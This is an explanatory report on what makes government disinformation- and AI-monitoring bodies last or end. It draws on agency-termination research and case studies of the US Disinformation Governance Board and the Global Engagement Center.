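# Why government bodies that monitor disinformation and AI last or get shut down

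## What these agencies do, and what research says about how agencies end

A monitoring body is a government unit that detects, analyses or reports on harmful information campaigns, AI systems or AI incidents. Most are young. Governments began setting up many counter-disinformation units after 2015, largely in response to Russian influence campaigns, and Britain and the United States announced the first AI testing institutes in late 2023. Several have already closed, and others have changed name, purpose or staff so much that it is not obvious whether the original body still exists.

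Counter-disinformation units search social media and websites for covert campaigns, usually foreign ones, and warn other parts of government or publish what they find. France's Viginum does this within the prime minister's security secretariat, and the Global Engagement Center did similar work at the US State Department. AI testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measure what advanced models can do, such as whether they can help someone carry out a cyberattack, often before companies release them. Incident-reporting agencies collect accounts of accidents and near misses, investigate the serious ones and publish the causes. The usual template is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Agencies of this kind are only starting to appear for AI.

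Every such body has a mandate, which is its assigned job and, by implication, the subjects it must leave alone. The mandate comes from a founding instrument, which is the statute, decree, executive order or internal memo that creates the body and sets its powers. The type of instrument determines who can undo it. A minister can quickly withdraw a memo, while a statute normally stands until the legislature votes again, unless it has a sunset clause, as the Global Engagement Center's did. An oversight arrangement determines who may inspect the body's work, demand its documents and question its head. The overseer might be a parliamentary committee, an inspector general, a court or an ethics board.

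### Four fates

In this report, a body survives if it keeps doing its assigned work after control of the government changes, and its durability is its ability to do so. Termination is the formal end of a body, by repeal, order, expiry or dissolution. Hollowing out is the loss of staff, money, leadership or publications while the body still exists in name. Political capture is when the party or leader in power uses the body for their own ends, and industry capture is when the body comes to serve the companies it should examine.

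A body can fall into more than one category over time. A government can starve it of funds for two years and then abolish it, or replace its leadership and then give it more money. Capture is the hardest to see from outside because a captured body may be fully staffed, have a growing budget and publish reports regularly.

The US Office of Technology Assessment is the standard case of a body that still exists in law but no longer operates. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to advise members on science and technology. Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and cut off the office's funding in 1995, which their leaders presented as a saving. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, add that many Republicans resented the office's move into subjects such as health care, which they thought lay outside its charter, and that the Democratic majority had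 allowed the expansion. The office closed, but Congress never repealed the statute, so an appropriation could in principle restart it without a new founding law.

The office also had good protection on paper. A statute placed it in the legislative branch, outside the president's budget review, and split its governing board evenly between the parties. This guarded it against a hostile president or a board dominated by one party, but not against a new majority in Congress, which controlled its funding.

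Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, codes the office as terminated in 1995. It was no longer producing assessments by 1996, but it still existed in law. Datasets mostly leave out agencies that suffered less drastic budget cuts. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge in a footnote that budget cuts can leave an agency "effectively dead", but they exclude such cases, partly because they consider them rare and partly because such cuts often come before a formal end anyway. That was reasonable given American experience up to 1997, when their data end, but it looks less safe now. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed nearly all the staff of the US Agency for International Development and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department, although Congress had passed no act abolishing the agency.

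A study summarised by Vanderbilt University (2017) classified federal agencies as liberal, moderate or conservative, and measured staff turnover when an agency's leaning clashed with the president's party. Yearly turnover was 6.2% on average and rose to 6.6% in the mismatched agencies after an election. So if a monitoring body loses half its staff within a few months, unhappiness with the new government is unlikely to explain the loss alone, and somebody probably cut the posts or the funding.

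### How often agencies end

Researchers who study agency survival use a measure from medical statistics called the hazard rate, which is the probability that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If the hazard rate were a constant 5% a year, 95% of agencies would remain after one year, about 90% after two, and about 60% after ten (0.95¹⁰). Half would be gone within 14 years.

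The first systematic count, Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), suggested a far lower risk. It compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 agencies, around 15%, had ended. Many readers took the answer to the title's question to be yes, or close to it.

David Lewis got a very different answer a quarter of a century later. He used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, which has an appendix of abolished agencies, to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. Lewis's article mistakenly gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's review of the work.

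Most of the gap between 15% and 59% comes from which agencies were sampled. Kaufman took two snapshots fifty years apart, so he missed any agency founded and closed between them, such as one that lasted from 1935 to 1950. Under the constant 5% hazard above, an agency founded in 1933 would have a 13% chance of surviving to 1973. Kaufman also left out independent agencies. Lewis notes that earlier research had suggested these may be less secure than agencies inside cabinet departments.

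Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it disappears entirely or if its name, location and function all change, even when some of its staff and work continue elsewhere. He therefore counts the four older narcotics agencies that the government eliminated when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration, even though supporters of tougher drug enforcement got what they wanted. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which dates from 1887 and is too old to be in the sample, also had work that outlived it. When Congress abolished it in 1995, its remaining duties went to a new Surface Transportation Board. The 59% thus refers to organisations, not to functions. American government rarely gives up a job once it has taken it on, but it fairly often dissolves the office doing the job. Much of a monitoring body's value lies in the office itself, because trained analysts and the trust of outside sources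 do not transfer automatically with a function.

*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, followed all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, it found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, with more change when control of Congress switched parties and a spike in eliminations in the first year of the Reagan administration. An agency can lose its programmes one at a time while still existing in name, so this study is the closest the older literature comes to measuring hollowing out.

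### Elections, statutes and age

Lewis's 2002 article also asked what moves the hazard. A president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began raises it by about 67%. Unified government, with one party holding Congress and the White House, roughly doubles it, because an agency's friends then control neither branch or both. The worst case is a swing from unified control by one party to unified control by the other, where Lewis puts the increase at 236%. Agencies created by statute are about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. (Kaufman had found no difference between the two.)

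In the 5% example, an unfriendly president raises the yearly risk to about 8.4%. If that lasted ten years, only 42% of agencies would remain, instead of 60%. A statute cuts the original 5% to 2.5%, which leaves 78% after ten years. With both a statute and an unfriendly president, about 65% survive. On these estimates, a statutory agency under an unfriendly president is slightly more likely to survive than an agency based only on an executive order under a friendly one.

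Lewis later studied agency design in more detail in the 2003 book *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* and the article *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004). The article covers 423 agencies, 250 of which had ended, and tests how the features Congress uses to limit a president's control over an agency affect how long the agency lasts. The statistical model predicts the logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so each coefficient can be converted into the factor by which a feature multiplies expected lifetime, other things being equal.

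| Feature | Expected lifetime multiplied by | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 1.6 | 42% of agencies |
| Outside normal White House budget review | 4.1 | 9% of agencies |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 1.5 | 14% of agencies; weak statistical support |
| Limits on members from one party | 3.2 | 5% of agencies |
| Regulatory work | 2.6 | 48% chance of lasting fifty years, against 25% for others |
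| Run by a board or commission | 0.5 | Before adding fixed terms or party limits |

The estimated effect of fixed terms in the table is barely distinguishable from zero, even though they are often recommended for new agencies. Being run by a commission, by itself, makes an agency less likely to last. Lewis suggests this is because commissions have a reputation for slowness that makes them easy targets. They become durable when the law adds fixed terms and party balance, as it did for the Federal Election Commission and the National Transportation Safety Board.

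These features probably help agencies last by making them harder to abolish. Lewis argues that they also make Congress less inclined to try, because an agency the president doesn't control tends to produce policy closer to what the middle of Congress wants, and the middle of Congress shifts more slowly than the presidency. Party limits support this second explanation, since they barely make abolition harder, yet agencies that have them still last longer. But Lewis did not measure what agencies decided, so the link between design and policy is an assumption.

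An agency can also last without staying independent. Lewis cites work by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast showing that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments, even though its members serve fixed terms. A body like that counts as a survivor in every dataset, but an outsider might reasonably call it captured.

Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of being ended starts low, climbs to a peak and then falls as the agency ages. They studied 398 of the agencies, leaving out temporary ones, and 57% of those 398 had ended. The pattern fits neither of the two theories they tested. One, associated with Anthony Downs, holds that agencies are most at risk at birth and grow safer as they gain allies. The other holds that politicians carefully insulate the agencies they create, which implies that risk rises with age,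 since the founding coalition is strongest at the start and then dissolves.

Their explanation is that politicians learn whether an agency is incompetent or disloyal mainly from rare, visible failures. Because abolition is expensive and hard to reverse, politicians wait until they have seen enough bad news before they act. Agencies that get through this period without a disaster may last indefinitely. The age at which the risk of abolition peaks is uncertain. The plain graph puts it at about five years, the fitted models between five and twelve, and the article's conclusion at twelve. The data also support an odd prediction of this explanation, that agencies are safer when the government runs a large deficit, because closing an agency costs money in the short run, in severance and in moving its duties elsewhere.

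These findings apply only partly to monitoring bodies, because Lewis left out advisory bodies, research institutions and any office too small for the *Government Manual*. A thirty-person disinformation team set up by memo inside a ministry would probably not have been in the data, and neither would some AI institutes. Such units have no statute and few allies in the legislature, so their risk of being shut down is likely to be higher than the averages here. The effects should still run in the same direction.

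### The British evidence

In a parliamentary system with two large parties, a new government can usually pass any law it wants. If American findings applied to such systems, many agencies would close after every change of governing party. Greasley and Hanretty (2014) tested this in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, using data on 723 British arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) between 1985 and 2008. They recorded 420 terminations over 5,713 agency-years.

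That is about 7% a year, compared with roughly 4% in Lewis's American data. The comparison is loose because the British count includes advisory committees, which Lewis excluded, and treats mergers and splits as endings.

A change of party had no effect. Greasley and Hanretty had expected a large one, but the hazard ratio was 1.001, where 1 means no difference. The reason for having the body did matter. Regulators faced about half the yearly risk of bodies that exist to represent consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty argue that a government that abolishes a regulator damages its reputation among investors for keeping promises. Bodies that supply expert advice had a risk about a quarter lower than the representative bodies, though the evidence for that is weaker. An AI testing institute with no power to bind anyone looks more like a source of expertise than a regulator, so the smaller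 reduction in risk would apply to it.

Legal form also mattered. Executive public bodies and non-ministerial departments, which have their own staff and often their own legislation, faced about half the risk of termination that advisory committees did.

Greasley and Hanretty offer several explanations for the missing party effect. Perhaps British governments don't build their preferences into agencies in the way American ones do. Perhaps each party spares the other's creations because it expects the same treatment later. Or perhaps agencies bend towards each new government just enough to be left alone. The last possibility is awkward for anyone who treats survival as success, because it means some bodies may last by giving up part of what made them worth keeping. The period also had only one change of governing party, in 1997, which is thin material for a finding about changes of party. (The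 authors do use yearly estimates of each government's position on a left-right scale, which gives them more variation than that.)

### Agencies built to fail

Terry Moe, a political scientist, traced the trouble to an earlier stage, when an agency's legislation is drafted. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), he argued that an agency's structure results from a fight between interest groups, and that its opponents keep fighting after they lose the vote on whether to create it. Because American legislation needs compromise, they get a say in how the agency works. They can press for divided authority, slow procedures, short authorisations and many openings for lawsuits. The main point, according to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of old graduate-student notes, is that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective".

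In one of Moe's examples, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, Congress put workplace inspections in the Labor Department, research in a separate institute and appeals in an independent commission. Employers who opposed the regulation altogether could then contest it in several places.

On this account, an agency's supporters also harm it. They expect to lose power eventually, so they bind the agency with detailed rules to stop the next government from redirecting it, and those rules then stop it from adapting. This is a serious problem for bodies that monitor AI, which changes every few months.

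Lewis raised a good objection to the protective half of the theory. The election that brings an agency's enemies to power also lets them change the law, so insulation protects the agency only if new legislation is hard to pass. Legislation is much harder to pass in the United States than in a two-party parliamentary system, where formal structure protects little, as Moe himself concluded with Michael Caldwell. Politicians in such systems do better to deliver benefits early and spread them widely, so that abolition upsets a lot of people. Few monitoring bodies can count on that reaction, because hardly anyone knows which influence campaigns failed to reach them.

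The sabotage half of the theory is hard to test. An opponent might propose a sunset clause in the hope that the body will lapse, but a supporter who wants a review in five years might propose identical text. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only from the drafting history, including who asked for what.

### Industry capture

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory of industry capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries actively seek regulation. A rule that keeps out competitors can be worth a great deal to each of a few firms while costing each consumer very little, so only the firms organise. Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks and lower where the railways had more short-haul business to lose.

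The theory explained a lot about agencies that set prices and issued licences, but it did a poor job of explaining the deregulation that followed. Sam Peltzman amended it in 1976, arguing that politicians trade off several groups' interests and rarely give one industry everything it asks for. Congress then deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, over the objections of many established firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board closed in 1985 and the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995. Both were textbook examples of captured agencies, yet the industries they regulated did not prevent their closure.

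In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter, who also co-wrote the study of agency lifetimes above, and the historian David Moss address the problem that people use "capture" for any decision they dislike. They define it as an industry intentionally acting to turn regulation consistently away from the public interest and towards its own. Proving capture therefore takes a defensible account of what the public interest required, evidence that policy moved away from it, and evidence that the industry caused the change. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the agency still does more good than harm. Abolition makes sense as a remedy only for strong capture.

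Britain's Food Standards Agency, one of Greasley and Hanretty's examples, shows how hard this standard is to meet. Labour set the agency up in 2000 after a decade of food scares, because the old agriculture ministry had been responsible for both promoting farming and policing food safety. After the 2010 election, the new government considered abolishing the agency, then kept it but took away its responsibility for food authenticity and for labelling, where it had argued against retailers' interests. When horse meat was later found in ready meals labelled as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes. The pattern fits industry influence, but it doesn't establish that retailers caused the decision, which is what Carpenter and Moss's test requires.

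AI testing institutes don't issue licences or set prices, so they mostly lack the powers that Stigler thought made agencies worth capturing. Capture is more likely to come from their dependence on the companies they test. An institute needs a company's permission to test its models before release, and it recruits from the same small pool of engineers as the companies. A company that dislikes a result can delay access the next time. Outsiders would not see a report that was never published or a test that the institute decided not to run. An investigator would therefore learn more about this kind of capture from the terms of the access agreements, and from who approves publication, than from the published record.

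## The US Disinformation Governance Board, April to August 2022

The Disinformation Governance Board was a committee inside the US Department of Homeland Security, which handles borders, disaster relief and infrastructure security. The department's secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, created it without a statute by signing a charter on 24 February 2022, which he could withdraw at any time. He announced the board on 27 April, paused it on 18 May and rescinded the charter on 24 August. Joe Biden was president throughout, so the research on hostile successors does little to explain why the administration closed a board it had created itself.

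### The plan on paper

Several of the department's agencies were countering false claims before the board existed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency tracked rumours after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, border officials answered smugglers' claims about immigration rules, and the cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran a website debunking election rumours in 2020. John Cohen, who helped found the board, told Politico that it was created because these agencies had different legal powers and nobody coordinated policy among them, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

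In September 2021 two senior officials, Robert Silvers and Samantha Vinograd, sent Mayorkas a memo with three options. He could let each agency continue on its own, set up a board to write common safeguards, or appoint a coordinator who would also bring the agencies' operations together. They recommended the board. It would not coordinate or oversee operations, and each agency would still deal with technology companies itself. They wanted the department to stay out of general disputes about what is true, and to respond only where the facts were clear and it had expertise. Grassley and Hawley (2022), two Republican senators, got the memo from a whistleblower and released it with the board's charter and other papers.

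The charter also assigned the board to coordinate and "harmonize" the agencies' work, and to be the department's point of contact on disinformation for companies, state governments and charities. Mayorkas had chosen the second option, but these duties brought the board partway to the third.

| Power | Did the board have it? |
|---|---|
| Remove posts, or order companies to remove them | No |
| Run operations against disinformation | No, the agencies kept these |
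| Write guidance on privacy, free speech, grants and contracts | Yes |
| Settle disputes between agencies | Yes, by majority vote, and members had to see that their agencies complied |
| Control agencies' budgets | Partly: agencies were to coordinate funding proposals with the board before submitting them |
| Speak for the department to outside groups | Yes |

The board had little oversight for a body whose main job was to guard civil liberties. The department's policy office and its lawyers co-chaired it, and nine other parts of the department had seats, including the privacy and civil rights offices. Nobody from outside the department had a seat. The charter did not require the board to report to Congress, and a member who thought a decision infringed on their agency's authority could appeal only to the secretary or the deputy secretary.

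### What the public heard

News of the board came out in a Politico newsletter on 27 April. At a budget hearing the same day, Mayorkas mentioned the board when Lauren Underwood, a Democratic congresswoman, asked him about false information in Spanish. *What exactly will new DHS 'Disinformation Governance Board' do?* (Ramirez Uribe and Cercone, 2022) described this announcement as seemingly unplanned. The next day the White House press secretary had no details and did not know who the board's director was. The department did not publish a fact sheet until 2 May.

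Officials described the board as a working group that would write guidelines to protect free speech, and said its concern was foreign states and people smugglers. They correctly said that the board had no power over anyone's speech, but on other points their statements don't match the internal papers.

The memo's examples of disinformation included conspiracy theories about American elections and false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and masks, which are largely domestic subjects. The board's director, Nina Jankowicz, told NPR that disinformation meant false or misleading information spread with malign intent (*She joined DHS to fight disinformation*, 2022). The charter, however, covered "mis-, dis-, and mal-information", and CISA defines malinformation as material based on fact but used out of context to mislead or harm. The board's remit therefore included honest mistakes and some true statements.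 Mayorkas told CNN that the department doesn't monitor American citizens, but Seitz and Merchant reported for the Associated Press that it does and has broad legal authority to do so (*DHS disinformation board's work, plans remain a mystery*, 2022).

Mayorkas and his critics also disagreed about whether the board had started work. Mayorkas testified on 4 May that it had not yet met. *Hawley Investigation* (2022), a release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, cited internal emails showing that the board's steering group had been meeting weekly since February. Under the charter, the steering group was a separate, non-voting body of lower-ranking staff, so Mayorkas's answer may have been literally true. At the same hearing he said that the board had not begun its work, a statement Republican senators quoted in *Following Whistleblower Revelations, HSGAC Republicans Demand Hearing on Biden Disinformation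 Governance Board* (2022). That statement is harder to defend. By then staff had drafted notes for Silvers to use at a meeting with two Twitter executives planned for 28 April. The notes proposed that Twitter join information exchanges on domestic violent extremism and irregular migration. They contain no request to take anything down, and Grassley and Hawley could not tell whether the meeting took place.

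### The objections

Hawley (2022) wrote to Mayorkas the day after the announcement, calling the board an attempt to police Americans' speech and demanding that he dissolve it. A week later, twenty Republican state attorneys general argued in *DHS's Disinformation Governance Board Must Be Disbanded* (Virginia Attorney General's Office, 2022) that Mayorkas had no authority to act because Congress had considered bills on disinformation and passed none. They also argued that people would keep their opinions to themselves if they thought officials were watching, and found it suspicious that the announcement came just as Elon Musk was preparing to buy Twitter.

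The suspicion about Musk was wrong, since Mayorkas chose the board model in September 2021, months before Musk's bid. The argument about authority was weak too, because the precedent the attorneys general cited limits an agency's power to issue regulations, and this board was going to write internal guidance. The chilling effect is harder to dismiss. It depends on what people believed about the board, and the department had told them very little. (Two of the signatories, from Missouri and Louisiana, also brought the lawsuit that reached the Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri*.)

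Civil liberties groups had a different complaint. Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) thought some of the fears were unfounded, because a board with real power to enforce truth online would be unconstitutional. But he told Ramirez Uribe and Cercone that the department had not made a compelling case for the board, and the ACLU said publicly that the department had not explained the board's scope or why it was needed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Knight First Amendment Institute and Protect Democracy (2022) wrote to Mayorkas on 3 May, and later welcomed the advice to drop the board. Because none of these groups belongs to the Republican right, their doubts are better evidence of a flaw in the idea than Hawley's letter is.

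Hardly anyone defended the name. Within days, critics were calling the board the "Ministry of Truth", after the propaganda ministry in George Orwell's *1984*. Jankowicz told NPR that officials had chosen the name before she arrived, and that by "governance" they meant governing the department's own work, not the internet.

Congress got almost no warning. The department sent lawmakers a short summary on the day of the announcement and held a call with congressional staff two days later, but Jankowicz could not answer some of their questions about how the board would fit with existing work. John Katko and Mike Turner, the senior Republicans on the House homeland security and intelligence committees, complained in writing that they had no information. The department then promised quarterly reports to Congress, which it could have offered before the launch.

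### The director

Jankowicz had researched Russian influence operations and advised the Ukrainian government. Critics went through her old posts. In 2020 she had treated the story of Hunter Biden's laptop as a likely Russian operation, and news organisations later authenticated material from it. She had also praised a podcast appearance by Christopher Steele, who compiled a discredited dossier on Donald Trump. Reason's *Nina Jankowicz's Faulty Record, Not Her Critics, Doomed the Disinformation Board* (2022) argued that the laptop story had been the main test of whether disinformation experts could set their politics aside, and that she had failed it. Mayorkas said he did not question her objectivity. Jankowicz said that she had kept her politics out of her work and that critics had taken her statements out of context.

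The criticism of her record was fair, but it mattered less than her critics assumed. Under the charter, as executive director, she proposed agenda items, ran the steering group and could speak at board meetings, but only the members, who represented the agencies, could vote. The attorneys general wrote that Mayorkas had put her in charge of identifying disinformation for the government, but the charter gave her no such job. The department could have explained this briefly on the first day.

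Jankowicz told NPR that over three weeks there were maybe three days at most when she had no death threat to report to the department. Some messages threatened rape, and some urged her to kill herself. People published her family's private details, and others attacked her in antisemitic terms, although she isn't Jewish. When she tried to defend herself online, officials reportedly told her not to do it again. She later sued Fox News for defamation over its coverage. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024, and an appeals court ruled against her in September 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nina Jankowicz, Former "Disinformation Governance Board" Director, Loses Libel Suit Against Fox* (2025).

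The Washington Post reported that officials decided on Monday 16 May to close the board, and that Jankowicz prepared to resign. The officials then decided to pause the board instead and offered her a way to stay, but she left on Wednesday. Two officials said Mayorkas acted because the row was interfering with the department's other work on disinformation (Merchant and Seitz, 2022, *New 'disinformation' board paused amid free-speech questions*). The department also suspended its internal working groups on disinformation, which some staff considered an overreaction.

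### The review

Mayorkas asked a panel of his advisory council for recommendations within 75 days. Michael Chertoff, who had run the department under George W. Bush, and Jamie Gorelick, deputy attorney general under Bill Clinton, led the panel. It reported in July that there was no need for the board. The full council agreed unanimously on 24 August, and Mayorkas terminated the board that day, as CNN's *DHS shuts down disinformation board months after its efforts were paused* (2022) reported.

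The panel wanted the department to keep countering disinformation. It called the agencies' work critical, so long as they addressed only disinformation that interfered with their legal duties and responded with correct information. The Washington Times (2022) quoted Chertoff as saying that officials had no "red pencil" for correcting every false statement in the world. The panel wanted the department's intelligence office to become the main channel for warnings, according to Curi's *Council Urges Mayorkas to End Embattled Disinformation Board*. Extracts in HSToday, a trade publication, show that those warnings could cover domestic extremists, high-volume spreaders of disinformation and dangerously inaccurate health advice.

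These recommendations kept most of what the board's opponents feared. The panel even advised the department to alert platforms to falsehoods they were hosting, a passage highlighted in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *4 outstanding questions the federal government needs to answer* (2023). Mayorkas had called it disconcerting that the agencies had done this work for years without guardrails, then closed the body that was supposed to write them. The foundation, a conservative group that had sued for the board's records, reasonably asked whether the agencies had guardrails now. Lancaster (2022), in *DHS Still Policing Disinformation Despite Dissolving Disinformation Governance Board*, had already reported in October 2022 that the department was still passing posts to technology companies for possible removal.

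The coordination problem remained. Two weeks before the termination, the department's own inspector general published *DHS Needs a Unified Strategy to Counter Disinformation Campaigns* (2022). An existing office could in principle supply that strategy, so the inspector general and the panel do not contradict each other. But Chertoff and Gorelick were reviewing a board that had already lost its director and its political support, and recommending its return would have taken some courage.

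### Would a better launch have saved it?

Jankowicz thought the launch caused much of the damage. She told CNN that the lack of information directed a lot of the attacks towards her personal life. The timing supports her, since the "Ministry of Truth" label was already widely used before the department published its fact sheet. The agencies' own work, some of it done under Trump, had drawn much less attention. The board might have seemed like the dull committee one official described to Politico if the department had given it a duller name, published its charter and briefed Katko and Turner in March. Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians abolish agencies after seeing them fail, and nobody had seen this board do anything except launch.

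Many opponents objected to the board's existence. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that the federal government should not decide what is true. Katko and Turner called the board "a political tool to be wielded by the party in control", and some disinformation researchers had a similar worry, according to CyberScoop's *DHS plans to overhaul disinformation efforts to 'increase trust with the public'*. The charter had no safeguard against such political capture, so a new secretary could have replaced the director and all the members without consulting anyone. CNN's Dana Bash asked Mayorkas about such a board under a re-elected Trump, though Common Dreams (2022), a left-wing site, complained that the question was brief.

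A more open launch would also have included publishing the charter and explaining the memo and its references to masks, vaccines and election conspiracies. That would have answered the wilder claims about the board, but it would also have given serious critics more material for their objections.

A competent launch would probably have got the board through the summer of 2022, but the board would have been much less likely to last. House Republicans were already promising investigations if they won the midterm elections, which they did that November, and after January 2025 a Trump appointee could have rescinded the charter with a signature. Mayorkas might have done better to have the department's existing civil rights office, which had a basis in statute, write the safeguards. Even that would have offered only partial protection, because the Trump administration cut most of that office's staff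 in March 2025.

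## The US Global Engagement Center, 2016 to 2025

The Global Engagement Center was an office in the US State Department that tracked propaganda from foreign governments and terrorist groups and paid other organisations to counter it. Unlike the Disinformation Governance Board, it had legal protection, because Congress wrote it into statute in December 2016. It operated under three presidents. Its authority expired on 23 December 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, although his administration wanted it renewed. The department moved the work to a new office, which Marco Rubio, Donald Trump's secretary of state, closed less than four months later.

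### From terrorism to foreign states

The State Department had been trying to counter terrorist propaganda since 2006 and had repeatedly replaced the office responsible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Engagement Center*, the center's direct predecessor was the Center for Strategic Counterterrorism Communications, which took over in 2010 and received its own executive order in 2011.

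President Barack Obama revoked that order in March 2016 and issued another, directing the secretary of state to set up the Global Engagement Center. The center still dealt with terrorism and addressed foreigners abroad. Nine months later, in Section 1287 of the annual defence authorisation act, Congress extended its mission to propaganda and disinformation from foreign states, and let it hire staff and make grants. The Republican senator Rob Portman and the Democrat Chris Murphy sponsored the section, which also had a sunset clause that would close the center eight years after the act became law. In 2018 Congress strengthened the wording, so that the center was supposed to direct other agencies' work on the subject as well as coordinate it.

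The statute did not guarantee the center funding. In 2017, under Trump's first secretary of state, the State Department reportedly left $19.8 million unused and did not request the up to $60 million a year that the law made available from the Defense Department. Portman and Murphy protested, and officials said they were reviewing the department's programmes. The center would have been an early case of hollowing out if the freeze had lasted, but its funding roughly tripled the next year.

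| Fiscal year | Funding |
|---|---|
| 2015 (the predecessor) | About $6 million |
| 2016 | About $16 million |
| 2017 | About $32 million (estimate) |
| 2018 | $98.7 million, including $20 million from the Defense Department |
| 2020 | $74.3 million |
| 2024 | About $61 million (estimate) |

The figures up to 2017 come from the Congressional Research Service. Those for 2018 and 2020 come from two reports by the State Department Office of Inspector General, *Audit of Global Engagement Center Federal Assistance Award Management and Monitoring* (2020) and *Inspection of the Global Engagement Center* (2022). The last figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *Embattled State Department office skirted mandate in funding ‘censorship’ groups*. At the time of the inspection, in late 2021, the center had 167 staff, 117 of them contractors. By 2024 it had about 125 staff in total.

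### Reports, grants and technology

The center's best-known product was *The Pillars of Russia's Disinformation and Propaganda Ecosystem*, a public report from August 2020 that used open sources to describe Russian tactics and Russian proxy websites. The center's analysts also used social media data to write reports for other officials, including one on troll farms in El Salvador.

Much more of the money went to grants. In 2018 the center made 39 awards worth $58.6 million, well over half its funding for the year. The statute let it support local independent media abroad, collect examples of disinformation and pay for research into the methods behind them. The center also sent money to embassies to award locally.

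The third tool was technology. The center ran contests in which companies demonstrated software for detecting disinformation and competed for funding. At one, held jointly with the British government in Bristol, a company called Semantic Visions won $250,000 (UK government, *Semantic Visions wins $250,000 Tech Challenge to Combat Disinformation*). Other contests funded developers in Taiwan, Israel and three African countries. The center also paid for Disinfo Cloud, an online directory of such software for governments and companies.

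### How a foreign mandate became a domestic dispute

Congress had allowed the center to spend its money only on countering foreign propaganda that threatened national security. But software that rates news sites works as well on American sites as on foreign ones, and the companies that sell it usually want customers both in the United States and abroad.

The dispute was mainly about two of them, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) and NewsGuard. GDI is a British organisation that rates news sites on their risk of carrying disinformation and gives advertisers a list of sites to avoid. NewsGuard is an American company that scores sites for reliability. Both had rated The Daily Wire and The Federalist, two conservative American outlets, as unreliable. In early 2023 the Washington Examiner reported that the center had funded GDI, and Republicans in Congress began asking for the grant records.

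The known payments were small. GDI won $100,000 in the center's U.S.-Paris Tech Challenge, which DFRLab's *US Paris Tech Challenge* (2021) describes as a contest to advance technology against disinformation in Europe and the United Kingdom. NewsGuard received $50,000. A letter from the House Committee on Small Business (2024) dates both payments to fiscal year 2018, although the Paris contest took place in September 2021. The committee called them subawards, so it may have used the date of the larger grant that funded them. A GDI affiliate received another $230,000 from the National Endowment for Democracy, a private foundation that Congress funds. The Daily Signal's *State Department Grantee Attacks Conservative Media, but Could Get More Tax Dollars* correctly treats that money as separate from the center's.

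There is no evidence that the center paid anyone to rate an American newspaper. NewsGuard declared in court that none of its State Department money had funded its ratings of domestic outlets. The two conservative publishers, who were suing by then, replied that this didn't matter. *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* (DiResta, 2026) explains their argument that the center had promoted NewsGuard's ratings by listing the company in Disinfo Cloud and paying for videos and posts about it. They also argued that money for GDI's general infrastructure supported its work on American sites.

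Under the infrastructure argument, the government would be answerable for almost anything a grantee does, and $100,000 is weak support for that. The promotion argument is better because it doesn't depend on tracing money. The US government was using a directory to recommend companies to the technology industry, and those companies' products included judgements about which American publications deserved advertising.

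Staff of the Republican-led House Committee on Small Business (2024) were harsher in an interim report that September. They wrote that the center had circumvented its international mandate by developing these tools and promoting them to companies that could restrict speech in the United States. They also conceded that much of the center's work was "reputable on its face", and that it had affected American businesses "intentionally or not".

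The department handled the inquiry badly. The committee first asked for award records in June 2023 and over the next year received two heavily redacted lists. When the committee issued a subpoena in June 2024, the department estimated a full answer would take until about March 2026. The center's authority was due to expire in December 2024, so the department was asking Congress to renew it while putting off questions about the center's spending until fifteen months after that date.

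### The lawsuit

The Daily Wire, The Federalist and the state of Texas sued the State Department and the center on 6 December 2023. The government replied that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had no injury that a court could trace to the department. It also said the center had never funded or promoted technology aimed at Americans.

In May 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas let most of the case proceed. It found that the complaint "sufficiently alleges" standing, which is a low bar, because at that stage a judge generally assumes the allegations are true. It dismissed one count, on the ground that the plaintiffs had not identified a final agency action for it to review. The judge, Jeremy Kernodle, then allowed the plaintiffs to demand evidence from the government, but he never ruled on whether anyone had violated the First Amendment. (In the related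 *Murthy* case, an appeals court had removed the State Department from an injunction because it saw no evidence to justify including it.)

The Trump administration had become the defendant by 2026, and it settled the case. Kernodle signed the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Consent Decree* (2026) on 8 April. Until 31 January 2036, the State Department may not knowingly use electronic tools to suppress, demonetise or downgrade Americans' protected speech, or ask others to do so. It may not fund or promote fact-checking or credibility-rating products intended for that use. Grants for developing such tools against foreign threats must carry written limits on domestic use, and the department must write to the two publishers every year to confirm its compliance.

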